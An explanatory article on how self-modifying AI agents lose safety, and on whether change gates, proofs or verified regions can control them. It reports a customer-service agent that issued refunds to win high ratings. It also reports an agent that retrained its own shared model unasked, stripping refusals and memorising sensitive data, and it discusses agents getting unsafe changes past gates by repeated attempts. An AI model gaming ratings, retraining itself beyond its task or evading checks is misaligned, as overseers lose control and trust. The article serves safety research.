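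The pattern was very different in a simulated 100-round customer-service job. The agent started with an empty memory, and other copies of the same model played the customers and rated its replies. Every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its safety stayed roughly stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings and tended to issue them whatever the customer had asked.

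The difference probably arises because training makes many small adjustments to the weights, each with little effect on any one answer. A memory takes full effect as soon as the agent retrieves it, and it can change how the agent handles every similar request. The habit can also reinforce itself, because each new refund may bring another good rating to store.

Regular testing works much better against a gradual decline than against a sudden one. If a model loses a little safety with every ten steps of training, its developers can see the trend and stop. The first 50 rounds of the customer-service run showed no such trend. The collapse may have been somewhat less abrupt than it looks, however, since ten test requests are very few. If an agent begins to mishandle one request in ten, it still has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of passing all ten tests.

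Zhao and colleagues observed a third pattern. When their agents stored experience while working, unsafe behaviour rose sharply in the early steps and then stayed high, and none of the seven models returned to its original level. For agents like these, a test after the first day's work would probably reveal more than a test after a year.

### How much the repairs recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for most of the problems, usually an extra sentence in the agent's instructions. An agent that can edit its instructions could delete that sentence.

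| What changed | Measure | Before the change | After it | With the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of repair work | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | Treat memories as references only |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | Treat memories as references only |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | Consider safety in the final step |
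| Model | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Extra safety training |
| Tools from the internet | Malicious projects refused | No earlier test | 7.28% | 69.0% | Check each project for safety first |

In the first three rows, the repair recovered only about a quarter of what the agent had lost. The last repair, which looks far more successful, corrected a different problem, because the agents had not previously been told to look for malicious code. Even with the instruction, almost a third of the malicious projects got through. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed, but did not test, scanning each tool before the agent saves it and having a second model check it again each time it is reused.

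*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of repair on nine models given deliberately misleading memories. On questions about subjects such as health and money, adding safety instructions cut the average share of unsafe answers in the first round from 76.2% to 55.5%. Letting the models search the web and correct their memories generally worked better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, for example, fell from 67% to 19%, but the rate rose to 30% by the third round when simulated users kept praising risky answers.

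So the more effective repair gives the agent more power to change itself. That is reasonable only if the agent can tell good memories from bad ones, but most of the models got worse at this with each round.

When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to the memory, their agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also failed at more harmless ones. Robot cells with large protective areas involve the same trade-off.

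### How far the results apply to newer agents

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and AI companies have since released much more capable ones. The tasks were simulations, and AI models judged most of the answers. Some sets of cases were very small, with 25 pairs of tasks for tools and ten test requests for the customer-service agent. A model playing a customer also produced that agent's ratings. Shao and colleagues reproduce rating instructions for a drone seller, under which the simulated customer must give high marks only if the seller lies. An agent could hardly learn honesty from such ratings, but real customers seldom rate sellers this way.

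Other researchers have adopted the method. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, includes memory and tool tests modelled on those of Shao and colleagues. Tests on models from 2026 are harder to find. The closest is probably *Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026), which studied agents that save skills from their work. It used four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Saving skills made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, but increased the harm they did on malicious tasks in 17. After a single successful job, an agent could save a skill that combined a useful procedure with an unsafe step.

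One of its results conflicts with the two earlier studies, in which harmless experience was enough to weaken refusals. The average rate of harm in new sessions was 13.1% after agents had worked on some malicious tasks, but only 1.5% when those tasks were replaced with harmless ones. RedCode-Gen uses open requests for malware, so the studies don't measure the same thing, and this may explain part of the conflict. A newer model may also be less easily affected.

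Xie and colleagues' results also give some reason for caution. Without biased feedback from users, the average share of unsafe answers in their tests showed no clear trend over three rounds (75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%). With biased feedback, it rose from 71.6% to 87.8%. On their tests of office and shopping tasks, Qwen3-32B did about as badly without any memory as with it, so its failures there had some cause other than memory.

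There is good evidence that stored experience can make an agent less safe. Several teams have found this with different agents, and the experiment with prompts of equal length rules out prompt length as the explanation. The 45-point fall in refusals is a much less certain guide to other agents, because it comes from one agent and one model, and the prompt changed along with the memory. It is an open question whether harmless work alone would make the best models of late 2026 noticeably less safe.

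### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

In all these experiments, the researchers had set up a procedure for changing the agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that changed its own model without being asked.

In the experiment, one copy of a model ran a coding agent, and another ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded the same file of weights. The application translated plain-language requests into commands in an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent only that users were receiving incorrect results and that it should make the system handle their queries correctly.

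The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to training software and the weights, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors, trained it further and deployed the new version. From then on, the application and every later copy of the coding agent used the retrained model.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's code. Capable models suggested retraining even without a hint in the task or files, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

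Irregular also showed that this kind of retraining can have side effects unrelated to the repair. In one test, the retrained model no longer refused something it had previously learned to refuse. In another, it memorized sensitive information from its training material and could repeat it later without access to the source. Both changes affected every service that used the shared model.

Irregular is a security company reporting its own work, and it has a commercial interest in customers taking such risks seriously. The setup was also unusually favourable to retraining, because the model could not have known an invented language and the agent had everything it needed to teach the model that language. The result is still plausible, since retraining is a normal way to fix a model that gives wrong answers and the agent had permission for each step. The person who asked for the repair had never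 considered that it might include a new model, so she would have had no reason to repeat the safety tests.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that flaws introduced into self-modifying coding agents through a benchmark often persisted in later generations, even when those generations had evolved on clean benchmarks.

### When an arm would be assessed again

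The integrator would reassess the box-stacking arm if the factory fitted a new gripper, raised the speed limit, moved the scanner boundary or installed a control program that changed the braking, but not just because the arm had recorded its thousandth box.

Most of an agent's changes have a counterpart on the first list. A new tool is like a new gripper, and retrained weights are like a new control program. A stored memory resembles the arm's record of boxes, but that record can't influence the arm's movements unless an engineer has written a program that uses it. A language model receives its instructions, memories and current task as one piece of text, and any part of that text can affect what it does. Zhao and colleagues measured this inside one model, Qwen3-32B. The stored experience strongly influenced the output through all the model's layers, while the influence of filler text of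 the same length faded in the deeper ones.

No established rule says when a new memory should lead to a new safety test. The legal triggers for reassessment mainly concern changes that a provider or customer makes, and they do not fit well when an agent writes a note to itself. Shao and colleagues come closer to such a rule with a checklist for people who deploy these agents. They recommend recording every self-modification, keeping earlier versions to return to, and testing each changed part for safety before the agent uses it. They also recommend that a person review any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits. The checklist is advice, and following it literally would take a lot of testing. An agent that stored 50 memories a day and was tested on the 160 requests of RedCode-Gen after each one would have to answer 8,000 test requests daily.

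A narrower trigger would depend on what the memory does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that safety work should begin when turning experience into a reusable strategy or procedure changes its source, its authority, how widely it applies, whether it exposes private data or whether people can undo it. By that standard, a note that one customer received a refund needs no test, but a rule to offer refunds to all customers does, because it applies more widely. The survey also warns that testing whether the agent still does its job well doesn't measure safety unless the test also checks for safety failures. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests an automatic check on each memory before the agent keeps it, and counts how many of the accepted memories later cause harm.

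Neither a check on each entry nor a test at regular intervals would be enough by itself. The memories that made the agents of Zhao and colleagues less safe were individually harmless, so each might have passed a check, and only a test of the whole agent would have revealed the problem. The customer-service run included such a test every ten rounds, but it found the refund habit only after the agent had acquired it.

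## Whether checking each change can replace certifying the machine

Developers could combine the two kinds of check by trying each change on a copy of the agent, testing the whole copy, and letting the agent keep the change only if the copy passed. This is a change gate, a check that accepts or rejects each change before it takes effect. If a gate were reliable enough, engineers could certify it once, protect it, and stop certifying every new version of the agent.

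### Gates made of tests

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes that developers write tests before they build the feature the tests protect. A computer runs the tests and returns pass or fail, and each change has to pass every earlier test as well as the new ones. The system therefore has to meet a target it did not choose. The paper's example system had 122 tests after its first series of versions and 563 by a later release.

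Rerunning the whole suite would guard against the loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues measured, but only if the suite included a refusal test. The gate also has to compare each new version with the original, because small losses can add up. If it rejected a change only when the refusal rate fell more than half a percentage point below the previous version's, fifty changes that each lowered the rate by exactly half a point would all pass, and the rate would fall from 99% to 74%.

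Even 563 tests can miss a rare fault, such as a script that deletes a customer's files every 29 February.

### Proof before every change

A proof can cover every situation at once, and Schmidhuber used this to design a much stricter gate in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with axioms (statements it takes as given) about its hardware, code, environment and goal. A proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs, and the machine makes a rewrite only when the searcher has proved that making it now will serve the goal better than continuing to look for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the machine can't make a small improvement that blocks a larger one. In a later survey, *2006* (2007), he notes that the machine may even make rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

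The guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the goal. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen goal would correctly prove that its rewrites serve that goal.

For the coding agent, the axioms are the main difficulty. To prove that keeping the date converter is worthwhile, the agent would need axioms about the files users will bring next month and about how its language model will respond when the converter is available. Nobody knows how to write those axioms. A machine that changed itself only when it could prove the change was beneficial would probably stay almost exactly as it was. Zhang and colleagues chose tests over proofs for the Darwin Gödel Machine because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial.

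### Why a prover can't vouch for its equal

Better axioms would not remove every difficulty. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an agent that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. This difficulty comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a fixed set of axioms and rules of reasoning, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for the statement "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

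If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. For example, suppose T proved that if it can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T also proves that 0 does not equal 1, it could then prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1. T would then have proved its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do.

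Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule.

1. The old agent can prove that the new one will act only on valid proofs in T.
2. To conclude that the new agent's actions will be safe, it also needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe". It needs this for actions that it has not yet examined.
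3. By Löb's theorem, T supplies that principle only for actions that T can already prove safe.
4. The old agent would therefore have to prove each of its successor's actions safe in advance, which removes most of the reason for building a faster successor.

The new agent may be perfectly trustworthy. The old agent just can't establish this in general by reasoning within T.

One way around the obstacle is to let each successor use slightly weaker rules, because a system can consistently assume that everything a weaker system proves is true. If the first agent has 100 such assumptions, each building on the last, and each successor has one fewer, the agent can replace itself 100 times. The last version can't approve another successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions that don't run out, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and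 their extension to uncertain environments was crude. In another 2013 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. This weakens the obstacle but doesn't provide a working method for checking each change.

A fixed checker outside the agent, which examines every change, is the practical solution because it never has to approve its own replacement. People can verify this checker by whatever reasoning they trust. The drawback is that the agent can never improve the checker, as a Gödel machine is meant to do.

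### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a fixed checker can't correctly classify every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a customer's files. Given any program Q that has no access to files, one can write a second program that runs Q and deletes the files if and only if Q finishes. A checker that worked on every program could therefore determine whether Q ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

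Some programs can still be verified despite Rice's theorem, which only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It allows a checker that accepts the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. For example, a gate could accept only scripts that contain no command for deleting files or using the network and that repeat each step a fixed number of times. It would reject many harmless scripts, but would never accept one that deletes a file, as long as its list of forbidden commands was complete.

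People have also verified complicated programs one at a time. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Proofs that slow would be impractical for an agent that saves several scripts a day, but its scripts are much shorter and developers can restrict them to simple forms.

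### Two conditions for a gate that runs for ever

A gate that rejects whatever it can't settle has to give up some good changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to calculate how many. At step n, let δₙ (delta) be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires that

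Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞

where Σ means the sum over all steps. The first condition keeps the total risk finite. The second prevents the gate from meeting the first by simply rejecting everything.

A gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition. If each of 100 unsafe proposals has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 proposals it is over 99%. If the gate instead gets stricter, so that an unsafe proposal at step n has a 0.01/n² chance of passing, the chances are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on, which add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.64%. The chance that any unsafe proposal passes therefore stays below 1.7%, however long the agent runs.

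A stricter gate also rejects more safe changes, because it relies on evidence such as a test score, and some unsafe changes score as well as safe ones. In the following example, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, and the average safe change scores one standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one. The gate accepts any change that scores above a threshold, which is the best possible rule here, and the threshold rises at each step.

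| Step | Chance of accepting an unsafe change | Chance of accepting a safe change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

The last column, summed over all steps, comes to about 0.25. If an agent proposed one good change at every step forever, the gate would accept, on average, about 0.25 changes in total.

Scrivens proves a general version. If the evidence for safe and unsafe changes overlaps, then

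TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. When δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p greater than 1, both sums are finite and the second condition fails. He gives a second proof that doesn't use this inequality. There is a loophole for risks that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln²n), for which a gate might meet both conditions.

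He therefore adds a result for a finite number of steps. Suppose the gate receives one safe and one unsafe proposal at each step, the bell curves are as before, and developers will tolerate an average of one accepted unsafe change over the whole run. The best gate then accepts about 9 safe changes in a run of 100 steps, 33 in a run of 10,000, and 87 in a run of a million.

### A region in which every change is safe

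Scrivens also describes a gate that meets both conditions, at least on paper. Engineers test one version of a controller thoroughly and measure its safety margin m, for example the smallest distance it keeps from any obstacle. They then find a number L such that changing the controller's parameters by a distance x moves its path by at most Lx. Every version within a distance

r = m/L

of the tested one must also miss the obstacles. The gate only has to measure how far the parameters have moved.

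In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tried this on a simulated robot that steers around three obstacles. The margin was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was about 0.0073. All 200 randomly chosen versions within that distance were safe. When the controller reaches the edge of the region, engineers can run the full test again and draw a new region around the current version.

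He also tried 18 gates that learned from examples to tell safe changes from unsafe ones, and none met the two conditions. One accepted 42% of the safe changes but also 37% of the unsafe ones. Another, which he retrained during the run, rejected every change after step 42.

The comparison favours the verified region more than it should. The verified gate accepted no random changes of the size used to test the learned gates. It accepted all 500 when the changes were about 30 times smaller.

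Other results show how the method can stall or fail. With obstacles close to a simulated arm, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten successive regions, and performance stopped improving after about the sixth. In one of the experiment's five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. A sound verifier would have accepted none, but Scrivens had estimated L from samples, so the true value may have been higher than his estimate. For smaller controllers, he could also calculate a value of L certain to be high enough.

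He then applied the gate to a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, during 200 steps of further training. The gate skipped the safety test on 151 steps because the weights had stayed within the region. On the other 49 steps, it tested the model with 50 harmful prompts, and the model failed 20 of these tests. The final model also failed. This is probably because a tiny change in the weights can flip an answer from refusal to compliance, which makes refusing a prompt unlike keeping a distance from a wall.

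Scrivens concludes that gates should verify changes instead of classifying them. But the important difference seems to be how much information the gate has. Each exact version of a controller is either safe or unsafe, so complete descriptions of safe and unsafe versions never overlap. The overlap appears when the gate uses only a summary, such as a test score. His proof that a classifier can't accept good changes at zero risk would also apply to a verifier if safe and unsafe proposals overlapped everywhere. The verified region is an exception only because it contains no unsafe versions, so even a gate that accepted everything there would make no mistakes.

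Both papers are preprints by a single author. In the theoretical one, Scrivens discusses how the appendices might be divided for a journal, so it had apparently not been through journal review when he released it. He says that the basic inequality is standard and that his contribution is how he applies it. He also lists cases that his theorem may not cover, including changes drawn from a discrete set, changes that developers have confined to a verified region, and short deployments of perhaps 100 steps. A script is text, and therefore discrete, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies directly to a coding agent's tools, although the arithmetic of how small risks add up still applies to them.

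### Improvements that make correction harder

A gate can also accept a series of changes that each improve the agent but together make it harder to correct. The agent chooses changes that raise its score now, but those changes can expand the range of things it can represent until it no longer learns anything general from a limited number of corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this conflict the utility–learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

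They illustrate this with a learner that sorts numbers into "yes" and "no" using a polynomial curve, answering "yes" wherever the curve is above zero. Suppose a teacher corrects the learner on ten numbers. A curve of degree 9 can change the answer nine times, so it can match any ten corrections, even ones the teacher chose by tossing a coin. Matching them is therefore no evidence that the learner will get an eleventh number right. A straight line can change the answer only once, so if it matches all ten corrections, the learner has probably found a real pattern.

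The coding agent could do the same by storing each correction as a special case. After ten complaints about careless deletions, it might have a note about each of the ten folders and still carelessly delete another one.

The standard measure of this flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples for which a learner could match every possible set of answers. For the curve of degree 9 it is 10. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if there is a ceiling on the VC dimension of everything it could turn itself into. They propose a gate with two requirements:

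- The change must reduce the error on a separate set of test examples by more than 2ε + τ.
- The new version must stay within a family whose VC dimension is at most K, which people fix before they look at the test results.

Here τ (tau) is the real improvement the developers require, and ε (epsilon) allows for luck in the test. For 95% confidence and n test examples, ε is roughly √((K + 3)/n), ignoring a constant factor. With K = 10 and 10,000 examples, ε is about 3.6 percentage points. Raising K to 1,000 increases ε to about 32 points, so a change would have to cut the error by more than 63 points to pass. A more flexible agent therefore needs far more test data before anyone can trust an apparent improvement.

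Every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, with high probability, which limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10% and τ is 2 points, the gate accepts at most ten changes. It therefore fails Scrivens's second condition by design. That casts some doubt on the condition, because an error rate can't keep falling by two points for ever, and an agent that stops after ten good changes has not necessarily failed.

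These results describe when learning is guaranteed to work, but it can also work without a guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn much better than such worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that an agent would exceed every ceiling assumes a score that directly rewards flexibility. They also assume that the examples come from one unchanging source, whereas an agent's tasks change. An agent that may write any program has no natural ceiling, so developers would have to impose one. Wang and colleagues consider the main open problem to be finding a measure of flexibility that people can compute for such agents.

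Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest testing correctability more directly. Developers would give each changed version of the agent a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour shifted overall, not just on those examples. The gate would reject a change if the agent responded too little to the corrections.

This gate, like the agent's other safeguards, has to be out of the agent's reach. If the agent may propose changes to the gate, something has to check those changes too, and the question Löb's theorem raises about provers comes up again. Wang and colleagues list external approval, hardware protection and monitors that nobody can edit as possible answers, each with limits, but do not claim to have solved the problem.

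### The long run and a finite number of changes

People who expect gates to fail in the long run can argue that every practical gate relies on incomplete evidence and so has some chance of error, and that an agent with no natural stopping point will eventually get a dangerous change past it. Engineers can reply that developers will retire any agent after a few years, and until then can restrict it to changes they know how to check.

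The size of the problem depends far more on the quality of the evidence about each change than on the agent's lifetime. Suppose an agent proposes 50 changes a day for two years, or 36,500 changes, and one in a thousand is unsafe. To keep the chance of accepting any unsafe change below 1%, the gate must accept each unsafe change with a probability of no more than about 0.027%. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on average, as in the table, the gate can accept only about 0.7% of the safe changes, or roughly 250. If they differ by four standard deviations, it can accept about 71%, or more than 25,000.

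Scrivens measured differences of less than 0.1 standard deviations, but he tested random changes to small controllers and used crude summaries as evidence. An agent's deliberate changes to its own code may be much easier to judge, or harder if the agent learns what the gate checks for. His experiments included no proposals designed to get past a gate, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer.

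An agent can defeat a gate by trying repeatedly, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. If it resubmits slightly different versions of an unsafe script, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, it has a 63% chance of getting one through within 100 attempts. Developers can limit attempts, or have a person review any change that has failed several times. They can also tolerate a higher error rate for changes that they can undo. Scrivens's conditions count every unsafe change equally, although a bad script that someone removes an hour later usually matters less than one that has sent private data to strangers.

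Restricting the kinds of change the agent can make helps most. If it may save only date converters that can't delete files or use the network, no saved script can cause harm in those ways, however many there are. A script could still convert a date wrongly, so the agent's work would need ordinary checks.

Memories are harder to restrict because any text may affect what a language model does, and retrained weights are harder still. For a network with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, Scrivens calculates that his proven limit allows about 2.3 steps of a light form of retraining before the weights leave the verified region. At that rate, a training run of 1,000 steps would need more than 400 full safety tests, and the developers would have to be willing to rely on each one.
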